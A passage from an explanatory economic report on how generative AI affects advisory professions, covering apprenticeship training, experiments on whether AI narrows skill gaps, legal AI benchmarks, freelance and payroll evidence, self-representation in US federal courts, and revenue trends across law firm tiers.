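Training can get worse even if beginners still find jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn only by working beside an expert and acquire that expert's level of skill. Suppose there are as many beginners as experts, and each expert who runs a team needs four beginners. Only the best quarter of experts then run teams, and they train all the beginners. If automation cuts the number needed per team to three, the best quarter train only three-quarters of the beginners. The other beginners learn from weaker experts,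 who previously could not hire anyone, and so become weaker experts themselves. Output rises immediately but can grow more slowly afterwards.

This could help mid-tier firms for a while. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. The effect would reverse if AI let the best experts run many more projects and so train more people in total, but Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better. According to research that Xu and colleagues review, companies that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less, while senior employment barely changed.

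### Where future experts would come from

Universities could take over part of the training. Garicano told William Blair that employers will not hire a graduate who can do a job 60% as well as it should be done if AI can already do it 80% as well, so universities will have to bring students closer to that level. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo recommends teaching general principles from several disciplines, which help people direct AI and judge its work. This would not replace everything juniors learn on the job, because much of what a senior adviser knows, such as how to handle a frightened client, is hard to teach in a lecture.

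Firms could also pay for practice that brings in no revenue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites mock trials as an early example of training separate from paid work, and predicts that new professionals will need far more of it. An elite law firm can afford to have associates argue invented cases for months. A ten-person accountancy may not be able to afford comparable training, and could lose the people it trains to bigger firms.

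Sharing the cost would make that risk easier to bear. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when employers provide certified training, and Garicano suggests that competing firms could train people jointly. Rayo considers contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for years after they qualify. These would move the cost from the firm to the trainee and might put off people without family money.

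The consequences of doing nothing would take years to appear, because today's experts are still working. Garicano told Epoch AI that the gap would show in ten or fifteen years, when too few people have enough experience to supervise AI that still makes mistakes. In law, Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis* that every competitor is using up skilled people that the whole profession needs to replace. A single firm has little reason to stop, since it saves money now and can hope to hire people trained elsewhere.

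## Does AI help weaker advisers catch up with stronger ones?

In the pricing example, a mid-tier adviser won 58% of potential clients by using AI to raise its quality while the top adviser's quality stayed the same. Researchers have tested for levelling, a narrowing of the quality gap between weaker and stronger advisers when both use AI, by giving the same tool to strong and weak workers. If AI does level advice, two premises of the hollowing-out argument weaken, because mid-tier advisers could use the tools to recover and top advisers would lose part of their lead.

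### Four early experiments

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, describes an online trial from early 2023 with 453 graduates, including consultants, marketers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

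In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41). Among those offered ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. People with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, and people with high first grades kept their grades and saved time. But a third of the group submitted ChatGPT's first answer untouched, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less. Their grades were no better than the grades for raw ChatGPT output. The gap closed largely because people handed in the tool's work.

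A study of customer support found a similar result in a real workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and novices about 30% more. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. (The first version, from April 2023, reported 14% and 34%, which people still quote.) In this case, agents did learn something from using the tool. Those who followed its suggestions more often improved faster, and the improvement lasted through periods when the tool was unavailable, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note in their review.

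Consulting is closer to the advice at issue. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did 18 tasks involved in inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. With GPT-4, they completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced answers that human graders scored 32% higher.

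In the 2023 working paper, which put the average quality gain at 40%, the weaker half of the consultants improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. These figures probably overstate how much the weaker half caught up. Each compares a half's score with GPT-4 to its score on an earlier task without it, and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next even if nothing else changes.

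The other consultants had to tell a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but a careful reader of the interview notes would reach a different answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would struggle without guidance. Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also got a short course in prompting. Yet the two AI groups' recommendations scored 6.9 and 7.3 for coherence, against 5.9 for those written without AI, so a client who could judge only the writing would have preferred the advice that was more often wrong.

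In a Kenyan study, clients used the AI tool themselves. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) followed 640 owners of small businesses such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and cybercafes. Half could put any business question to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The other half received a written business guide, which only one owner in the whole sample later mentioned when describing changes to the business. On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But it lowered both by nearly 10% among owners who had been doing worse than the median, and raised them by about 15% among the stronger half (the researchers give their own account in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The harm to weaker owners is the firmer result, since an early draft of the paper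 gave a 95% range for the stronger half that ran from a slight loss to a large gain.

### Using an answer and choosing one

The stronger and weaker halves of the Kenyan sample asked similar questions and received similar advice. The average owner got nearly two dozen suggestions, some generic ("lower your prices") and some specific to the business. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices and buy advertising, which reduced their margins. Among the stronger owners, one with a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and one with a car wash sold cold drinks to waiting customers. The difference plausibly lay in the owners' judgement about which advice to use, but the experiment did not test judgement directly. This explanation comes from an exploratory reading of chats and survey answers, and it replaced the researchers' earlier idea that weaker owners had asked about harder problems.

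Still, the explanation would account for much of the disagreement between the trials. A marketer can hand in a press release written by an AI tool unedited, but a shopkeeper who asks the tool how to save the shop gets a list of suggestions and still has the hard part left, which is choosing among them.

Suppose three advisers produce work worth 50, 70 and 90 points, and a tool produces work worth 75. If each adviser submits the better version, the scores become 75, 75 and 90. The weakest adviser improves most, and the strongest only saves time. If all three submit the tool's version without checking it, everyone scores 75, so the strongest adviser's work gets worse. On a difficult case, the tool's work might be worth only 40 but read just as well. An adviser who can't tell would then drop to 40. Some consultants' work got worse in this way on the brand question, where the gap between stronger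 and weaker consultants did not narrow. The knowledge-hierarchy model of Ide and Talamàs also predicts that a co-pilot helps those who know less than it does, but the model leaves out misleading answers.

How an employer divides the work can matter as much as the tool. In a telemarketing trial that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, an AI system called customers first and passed on only those who showed interest. Skilled sales staff sold more, but less skilled staff slowed down and reported more stress because only the hard conversations were left. Mid-tier advisers could have the same experience if their clients ask a chatbot first and call only with problems it could not solve.

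### Later trials

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the research up to September 2025. The table gives six further trials from their review, starting with those in which weaker participants gained most.

| Participants and work | Tool | Average effect | Effect by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 law students, six drafting and research tasks | o1-preview, an early reasoning model | 12–28% faster, better quality on most tasks | Weaker students' quality improved most |
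| Software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer | AI coding tools | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers gained more |
| 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, three office tasks | ChatGPT | Faster and better on all three | Gaps between educational and occupational groups did not close |
| 349 Korean undergraduates, maths problems | GPT-3.5 | Lower scores | Weaker students lost more |
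| 129 student debaters | GPT-4 | No significant effect | Only the strongest benefited |
| 40 telephone sales staff | Custom chatbot that found interested customers | More sales by skilled staff | Skilled staff gained; the less skilled slowed down |

The law trial is the most relevant to advisers. In it, levelling persisted when the tool improved from GPT-4 to a reasoning model, at least on legal work with a clear goal. The gains were largest on the most complex of the well-defined assignments. On a more ambiguous one, results were uneven, and some strong students did worse with AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. In the UK trial, gains were smallest on the most ambiguous task, a policy assessment, where the gaps between participants widened slightly. Over 70% of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks, which probably makes levelling look more general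 than it is, because clients often pay an adviser to work out what the problem is.

A newer field experiment, at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger customer-service agents partly by making the strongest worse. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Customers reached these agents only if a chatbot had failed to help them. Overall, chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The weakest agents improved most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers come back. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the best agents used the assistant, they left each customer waiting longer while they attended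 to others.

Alibaba built that assistant in 2023, and human agents could ignore it, so the trial is weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026, which can carry out a whole assignment. Conlon and Schwardmann's computer-game experiment is better evidence, because an AI agent built the entire product. Some of the gap between professionals and amateurs remained, but it mattered little commercially because the AI alone outperformed both.

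In an older example from medicine, cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with an image-recognition system that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, seeing its predictions slowed the radiologists down and did not make them more accurate. They gave the predictions too little weight or combined them badly with their own. A mid-tier adviser in that position doesn't benefit from levelling, because a client would do better with the tool alone unless the adviser has information the tool lacks or can take responsibility for the result.

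### What tools can do without an adviser

How near the tools are to matching an adviser is easiest to see in law. Zhang and colleagues bring together several public tests.

| Test | What counts as success | Earlier best | Best in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Right answer to a legal-reasoning question | About 64% (early 2023) | 89% |
| Legal Research Bench | Every requirement of the task met | 48% (July 2026) | 55% |
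| Legal Agent Benchmark | Every requirement of the task met | About 7% (May 2026) | 25% |

The legal software company Harvey created the Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests whether a model can carry out a piece of legal work from start to finish. In October, the best model fully passed only a quarter of the tasks, but that was more than three times the share in May.

A separate run of the same benchmark, on 1,251 matters in 24 areas of law, looks much better for AI, with the best general model meeting about 83% of individual requirements. The two results are compatible because a model that met each of a task's ten requirements 83% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten only 16% of the time. Three tests from micro1, which employs Zhang and colleagues, also give partial credit, and the best models scored between 50% and 58% on them. On one of these tests, LegalReasonBench,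 no model finished any matter in full.

At a 25% pass rate, AI is a good assistant for a competent lawyer but a risky replacement for one. Suppose a small law firm has 100 matters that each take four hours by hand. If AI drafts all of them, and the firm takes an hour to check each draft and two hours to repair each of the 75 that fall short, the total is 250 hours instead of 400. If the pass rate rose to 75%, the total would fall to 150. A client who used AI without a lawyer would spend almost nothing but get 75 flawed documents, without knowing which they were. Some of the flaws would be trivial, since a document fails if it misses one requirement.

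The pass rates measure models against a list of requirements, not against what an ordinary lawyer would produce for a typical fee. Lawyers miss things too. If a typical mid-tier lawyer would fully pass only 40% of these tasks, a model that passes 25% would be closer to parity than it sounds. Lists of requirements also suit contracts better than coaching or therapy, where much of the value comes from the conversation. The January APEX-Agents score for consulting and banking is already out of date.

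Experiments on people take much longer than tests of models. The Boston Consulting Group study appeared in a journal in March 2026, almost three years after the version of GPT-4 it tested (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). The brand question that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 therefore does not show where a current model would fail. The broader finding, that even these consultants often did not notice when the tool was wrong on familiar kinds of problems, is more durable.

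### From a faster adviser to a surviving firm

None of these trials measured fees or tracked which advisory firms closed. Whitney Zhang, who ran the writing experiment with Shakked Noy, told MIT News in 2023 that policy would need to be very different if AI raised the pay of lower-paid workers than if it raised the pay of those who already earned the most.

An adviser who charges $200 an hour for a ten-hour job earns $2,000. Suppose AI cuts the time by 25%, as it did for the Boston consultants. If the adviser bills by the hour, the client pays $1,500 and the adviser needs a third more clients to earn the same income. If the adviser charges a fixed fee of $2,000, the client saves nothing and the adviser earns $267 an hour, until a rival with the same tool offers to do the job for $1,500. An experiment that finds a 25% gain in speed is equally consistent with each of these outcomes.

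Levelling will protect the middle tier only if mid-tier firms gain more from AI than elite firms do and clients can see the improvement. The firms must also keep some of the saving or win enough new clients to replace it. Clients who could buy the same tool for a few dollars must still want to hire the firm.

The evidence that AI helps weaker firms catch up with stronger ones is indirect. Trials that find AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers usually compare people at one employer. Even the weaker half of the consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) are elite advisers, so their catching up with colleagues does not show that a small local consultancy would catch up with BCG. Noy and Zhang's participants came from many employers, but they wrote short, generic documents.

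Among 41 American law firms, Zhang and colleagues found that those rated highest for their use of AI earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for the lowest-rated group. This fits the idea that less expensive firms have more reason to adopt AI, but the relationship is weak (a correlation of 0.32), the ratings come from junior lawyers, and all 41 firms are large. The comparison also covers only adoption, so it doesn't show which firms have gained from AI.

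Clients seem to notice a difference when advisers use AI, though perhaps not in the quality of the advice. At Alibaba, customers gave higher ratings without getting better solutions, and in the consulting experiment the less accurate recommendations read better. AI may therefore make a mid-tier adviser look as good as an elite one before it makes the advice as good, and it may do the same for an incompetent adviser. If clients judge by presentation, competent mid-tier firms would lose one way to distinguish themselves from bad ones, and clients might rely more on famous names.

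Saving time does not automatically lead to more client work, either. In a trial of 7,137 employees at 66 large companies, summarised by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, regular users of Microsoft's AI assistant cut the time they spent on email by 31%, or 3.6 hours a week, but produced no more documents than before. The researchers did not measure whether the hours went into better work, other work or rest. An advisory firm that pays for the tool is worse off if it cannot bill for those hours or fill them with work for new clients.

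The last assumption is weakest for routine writing. Graders detected no improvement from Noy and Zhang's professionals over ChatGPT's own text, so a client who had typed in the same request would have received work just as good. The Kenyan trial suggests that clients may still need help with open-ended problems, since the weaker half of the owners did worse with an AI adviser than without one. A human adviser might have steered them away from cutting prices, but the trial had no group with a human adviser, so nobody knows whether an ordinary one would have done better or whether the owners could have paid for one.

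If clients were leaving for AI tools, billable hours should fall first in the areas where AI is best. Zhang and colleagues compared nine areas of legal practice and found no systematic sign that hours fell faster after 2022 in those where models score higher. Patent and tax work, where models do well, was already losing hours before generative AI arrived. Hours at midsize American firms grew by roughly 5% in the second half of 2025, while those at the largest firms were nearly flat over the year. AI helping weaker advisers catch up would produce that pattern, but corporate clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms years before those firms' lawyers had AI to help with it.

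## What fees, earnings and volumes of work show so far

The trials of AI tools measured speed and quality, but not what later happened to clients and fees. Market records provide some of this information. The earliest come from online freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, so researchers can track monthly changes in prices and job numbers.

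### Freelance platforms

Most freelancers on these sites sell text, images or code, and few sell advice. But a shop owner who hires a copywriter online is buying standard work from a competent stranger, and many mid-tier advisers sell something similar.

In a 2024 study, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou tracked freelancers on a large platform before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared people in exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, with people in occupations the tool hardly affected. In the months after the release, the exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less, which implies roughly 3% less per job. Freelancers who sold images had similar losses after image generators came out.

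Hui and colleagues found no sign that strong ratings and plenty of past work softened freelancers' losses, and some signs that the best freelancers lost more than the rest. This fits the view that AI narrows the gap between top sellers and the others, rather than concentrating work among a few superstars. A client who can get competent text from ChatGPT has less reason to pay extra for a writer with a good record. But the best-rated copywriter on a freelance site is still a mid-tier seller by the advertising industry's standards, so this is better evidence about the middle of the market than about elite firms.

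Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) sorted clients' job posts into 116 groups of skills and judged whether ChatGPT could replace each one, assist it or do neither. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% compared with earlier trends, and jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but demand for beginners fell in the skills that AI could assist.

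Experience therefore seems to have helped in work that ChatGPT could do only in part, such as much software work. Clients still hired people for these jobs but wanted fewer beginners, as Autor and Thompson's account of expertise predicts. A strong record was little use in jobs that ChatGPT could do entirely, such as writing a product description.

These percentages are easy to misread because they compare one kind of work with another. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, reports that Demirci and colleagues found that posts for easily automated writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. If a platform started with 100 posts of each kind, the automatable posts might have dropped to 79 while the others stayed at 100, or dropped to 90 while the others rose to 114. Both are relative falls of 21%, but writers and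 coders lose about twice as much work in the first case.

Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, sixteen thought it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen said both. Eleven of the sixteen expected it to hurt other people, such as beginners or those in another trade. But some of the freelancers' own prices were falling. One, who had left graphic design for academic writing, said designers once had an unwritten rule against charging less than $5 for a logo but now charge $1 to $3. The freelancer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then template sites and AI.

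Clients also used AI to argue for lower fees. When Israt Jahan (a pseudonym), who works in search engine optimisation and social media marketing, asked a client to explain a low offer, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." This argument can work even if the client is wrong or has not tried using AI. It may work better still against advisers, because clients who cannot judge an adviser's work also cannot judge whether a chatbot would have done as well. Some clients who did try AI came back. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60–70% of a software project with AI, get stuck and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it, which could shift demand away from beginners.

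Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each adopts AI to stay ahead, and prices fall because competitors and clients have the same tools. In the earlier pricing example, many mid-tier advisers with identical tools also competed their fee down to cost. But only three participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most were students. The interviews show how AI can push prices down but don't measure how often it does.

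Freelancers on online platforms also lack most of the protections advisers have. A buyer can judge a logo by looking at it, and designers don't need a licence. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the squeeze to be strongest under these conditions, so it should affect accountants and therapists later and less.

### Payroll records

Pay for salaried work changes more slowly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for other changes at each employer. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed, so employers adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

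The first version, from August 2025, gave 13%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues appear to describe this as a cut in hiring by companies that adopted AI, but the figure comes from comparing occupations, whether or not the employer had adopted AI.

Higher interest rates are another possible cause. American rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and companies often respond to expensive borrowing by taking on fewer trainees. Comparing people within the same company controls for a general slowdown there, but not for a tendency to cut junior office jobs first.

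Danish records seem to contradict the American ones. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. The occupations included accountants, lawyers, financial advisers and teachers, so this is the payroll study closest to the market for advice. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3–7% of that gain reached their pay. For an accountant on $80,000, a 3% saving is worth $2,400 a year, and a twentieth of that is $120.

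Both studies may be right. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and lose 16% of them, total employment falls by only 1.3%, which would barely show in an average over workers of all ages. The Danish estimates also follow people who had jobs when the surveys went out, so they are poorly suited to detecting graduates who were never hired.

The choice of comparison also affects what a study can detect. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who used chatbots, or whose employers encouraged them to, with other workers. In Hasan's adoption bind, the price of a task falls for everyone who sells it, including people who never used the tool. Comparing users with non-users would not show that fall, but comparing occupations could.

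The American pattern fits a knowledge hierarchy in which AI does the work of juniors, while the Danish pattern fits AI as a weak co-pilot, which changes few people's pay in Ide and Talamàs's model. The Danish data end in 2024, before the arrival of agents that can complete long assignments, so they don't show how such agents affect accountants. Neither study groups employers by what they charge.

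### People who go to court without a lawyer

Law is the best-measured of the professions, partly because courts record who appears without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, in which at least one party represented themselves. From fiscal 2005 to 2022 (years ending 30 September), the share averaged 10.7% and stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. It was 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The figures exclude four territorial districts, as well as northern Florida, where hundreds of thousands of short complaints about military earplugs would have dominated the total.

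The researchers' employer, micro1, has a commercial interest in legal AI, but the figures on courts, jobs and spending do not depend on its benchmarks.

Self-representation could rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in filing fees or in how clerks record cases. To account for this, the researchers used prisoners as a comparison group, since they file in the same districts, with the same judges and clerks, but presumably have much less access to chatbots. About nine in ten prisoners already represent themselves. If a local change in the courts had caused the rise, it should have affected both groups.

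The estimate is the change in the non-prisoner share minus the change in the prisoner share within each district. From 2022 to fiscal 2025, it was 6.6 percentage points. The non-prisoner share rose by 5.2 points, from 11.6% to 16.8%, so most of the remaining 1.4 points must come from a fall in the share of prisoners without lawyers. The prisoner share was already falling by about 0.2 points a year before ChatGPT, which widens the gap between the groups even if nothing new happens. Removing this older trend lowers the estimate to 5.7 points. The exact figure matters less than the fact that all three are several times larger than the usual yearly movements.

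The timing also fits an effect from AI. Relative to prisoners, non-prisoners moved by 0.3 points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 40 million to 150 million to 490 million. The researchers admit that any gradual change that sped up after 2022 would look similar, but the kinds of case involved make AI a more convincing explanation.

| Type of case | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, average 2010–2022 | In 2025 |
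|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The rise was largest where the plaintiff has to write a long complaint, a task that a chatbot makes easier. Self-representation fell in social security appeals, where the law caps representatives' fees and most claimants have a representative. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form and generally keep lawyers out of the hearing.

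Lawyers did not lose as much business as the rise in self-representation might imply. Between 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases rose from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which every party had a lawyer rose from 169,308 to 205,232. If all 19,143 extra self-represented cases had taken a client away from a lawyer, lawyers would have lost about 8.5% of the cases they would otherwise have handled. The true loss is probably much smaller, because many people with civil rights claims cannot find a lawyer willing to take them, and a plaintiff who files alone gives the defendant a reason to hire one. But 2022 was a low starting point. Compared with 2019, fully represented cases were 3% lower in 2025 and self-represented cases were 62% higher.

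This is the clearest case so far of the cheap tier growing, and it fits the model in which easier drafting brings in people who would otherwise have dropped their claims. These people may not benefit much, since Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss complaints written with AI more often than others.

### Spending on lawyers, and lawyers on the payroll

American household spending on lawyers jumped before ChatGPT was released, so AI did not cause the rise, but the years of rapid adoption have not reversed it. If chatbots were taking many clients from ordinary lawyers, households should be spending less on legal services. After inflation, their spending on lawyers fell by about 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2019. It was 8.9% above that declining trend in 2022, 6.6% above it in 2023 and 12.1% above it in 2025.

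Total spending can hold steady while clients leave, as with the practice that loses clients but keeps its revenue. The household figures rule out a collapse in what people pay lawyers, but the number of people who have a lawyer could still have fallen.

Companies have another way to stop paying a law firm, which is to hire lawyers of their own. This makes sense once a company has enough work of the same kind. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the smallest annual volume that justifies doing the work inside is

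$$q^* = \frac{F}{p_o - c}$$

where $F$ is the yearly cost of keeping the expertise in house, $p_o$ the price an outside firm charges for each piece of work and $c$ the cost of each piece done inside. A company that would spend $200,000 a year on an in-house team, pays an outside firm $5,000 a contract and could do each one for $1,000 should hire the team if it has at least 50 contracts a year.

AI could halve the team's cost to $100,000. But if the outside firm also uses AI and lowers its price to $3,000, the threshold is still 50 contracts, and the company has no new reason to hire.

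American data show no clear shift. Among lawyers employed outside the public sector, the share working somewhere other than a law firm rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. Industries that took up AI faster did not hire more lawyers. But employment is a slow indicator of work leaving law firms, because a company's existing lawyers can use AI to take on more contracts before it recruits anyone.

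### Law firms by tier

The best American source on fees and workloads at different price levels is Thomson Reuters, an information company that collects financial results from law firms. Its *2026 State of the US Legal Market* (2026) covers 184 firms. Fifty belong to the Am Law 100 (the hundred American firms with the highest revenue), 58 belong to the Second Hundred, and 76 are "midsize" firms that rank below both.

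These midsize firms are in the middle of the corporate market, not the whole profession. Standard rates at the top firms passed $1,000 an hour in 2025, compared with roughly $600 at other firms, and a family that wants a will pays much lower rates. Because the sample includes no low-priced firms, it can show work moving between the middle and the top, but not from the middle to chatbots.

For most of 2025, work moved towards cheaper firms. In the second quarter, demand fell by 0.6% at the Am Law 100 and rose by 2.6% at the Second Hundred and 3.5% at midsize firms, according to ABA Journal's *Second quarter was 'unnaturally calm' for law firms amid 'tumultuous' backdrop*. The Thomson Reuters Institute attributed the third-quarter pattern to large corporate clients shifting work to firms with lower rates. Midsize firms' growth then reached the roughly 5% already mentioned. Over the whole year,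 the Am Law 100 firms in the sample billed only 0.1% more hours.

Revenue at the biggest firms nevertheless rose 13%. They raised the rates they agreed with clients by about 9%, which together with the change in hours accounts for roughly nine of the 13 points. The revenue figure covers all hundred firms and includes foreign offices and fixed fees, so it need not match the figures for rates and hours.

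Fees at the largest firms rose while hours stayed flat, as they would under a selection effect, but most of the rise was probably common to the whole market. Midsize firms also raised their rates, by 6.0%, in the same year that they gained price-sensitive clients, which selection cannot explain. That leaves about three percentage points of the rise at the largest firms to be explained by selection, a richer mix of work, or something else specific to those firms.

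Thomson Reuters Institute's *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) reported that growth in demand slowed at the end of 2025. Midsize firms began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2026.

| | Am Law 100 | Second Hundred | Midsize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand, second quarter of 2025 | −0.6% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Growth in agreed rates, 2025 | 9.3% | about 7% | 6.0% |
| Growth in agreed rates, first quarter of 2026 | 9.8% | about 7% | 5.3% |
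| Growth in technology and knowledge spending per lawyer, year to first quarter of 2026 | 8.4% | 8.0% | 6.2% |

The slowdown in midsize firms' rates was the first in any group since 2021, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). The Institute suggests that these firms were holding back on price to attract price-sensitive clients, and judges that the plan was not working. In a separate analysis, it found that demand at midsize firms grew by 2.6%, mostly in smaller, specialised practices. That was less than the average for the 200 larger firms.

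This is hard to explain as a simple choice between price tiers. If a firm charging $1,000 an hour raises its rate by 9.8% and one charging $600 raises its rate by 5.3%, the gap between them grows from $400 to $466 in a year. If quality does not change, some clients should move to the cheaper firm. Either clients came to think that the top firms' advantage had grown, or they would not have given the kind of work available in early 2026 to a cheaper firm at any price.

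Midsize firms' expenses were also growing faster than their fees. A hypothetical firm with $10 million in fees and $6.5 million in costs makes $3.5 million in profit. If fees and costs both grow by 8%, so does profit. If costs grow by 10% instead, profit grows by only about 4%, to $3.65 million. The institute projected that midsize firms' profits would grow roughly half as fast as those of larger firms, but said that no crunch was imminent. Miranda (2026), in *Q1 2026 LFFI analysis*, traces the problem to rates. The largest firms put the proceeds of their rate increases into technology and other infrastructure, while midsize firms struggle to cover their existing costs.

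The most recent comparison by tier, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), reports that productivity, or the hours each lawyer bills, rose at the Am Law 100 and the Second Hundred in the second quarter but kept falling at midsize firms. Profit per head still grew faster than revenue per head at midsize firms, as it did at larger ones. Revenue at large American firms rose by an average of 12.4% in the first half of the year, and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) links the increase to higher rates and AI-related work. AI gives companies new contracts to negotiate and new rules to follow, and some of them hire expensive lawyers to help.

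Britain has a similar gap, though even higher up the market. The top 100 law firms there are still growing, but PwC finds that the ten largest are pulling away from the other 90 (Rose, 2026, *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*).

The top American corporate law firms have been growing revenue faster than mid-tier firms in 2026. Hollowing out would also require a low-cost tier to take corporate work. People who sue without a lawyer are mostly not clients of firms that charge $600 an hour, so their cases are weak evidence of that shift.

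The top firms' extra hours come from people, rather than from the pattern the superstar model describes, in which a few experts serve many more clients through software. Associates (junior lawyers) and partners without a share in the firm took on most of the new work in the second quarter, while equity partners' hours fell. Non-equity partners' hours, relative to those of equity partners, reached their highest level since 2018. Spending on technology and on staff both rose. In autumn 2026, Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth* reported that American legal employment had also grown for six months in a row. None of this looks like the fall in junior jobs that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in exposed occupations generally. Law firms may be an exception because clients still pay for a junior's hours, or the fall may reach them later.

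The difference in technology spending could matter more over time. After five years at the growth rates in the table, an Am Law 100 firm would spend about 50% more per lawyer than at the start, and a midsize firm about 35% more. As with McKinsey's Lilli, the value of the extra spending depends on whether private tools turn out to be better than the general models anyone can rent.

### AI and older shifts

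Much of the movement between law firms began before AI tools, since companies were already sending routine work to cheaper suppliers by 2010. Above the Law's *Trouble for Midsize Law Firms* (2026) revives a forecast from before 2020 of a barbell-shaped market, in which giant firms succeed through scale, specialised boutiques succeed through expertise and agility, and midsize firms struggle because they lack these advantages. Recent figures partly support the forecast, but they don't by themselves show that AI is the cause, because the same prediction seemed reasonable before ChatGPT.

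The business cycle also affects which tier of firms does best. In late 2022, when lawyers at all three groups of firms were billing fewer hours, midsize firms held up best and the largest did worst. By mid-2026 the order had reversed. In between, companies moved work to lower-priced firms and then apparently stopped, and the war in Iran delayed mergers and restructurings in early 2026. A single good or bad year for midsize firms is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI.

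Zhang and colleagues' comparison of practice areas shows a decline that began before AI. The correlation between an area's AI score in 2026 and its change in billable hours is −0.65 for 2019 to 2022 and −0.36 for the period after 2022. The totals for 2019 to 2025 show the areas where AI is strongest shrinking, but it would be wrong to conclude from those totals alone that AI caused the decline. Neither correlation is firm, because there are so few practice areas.

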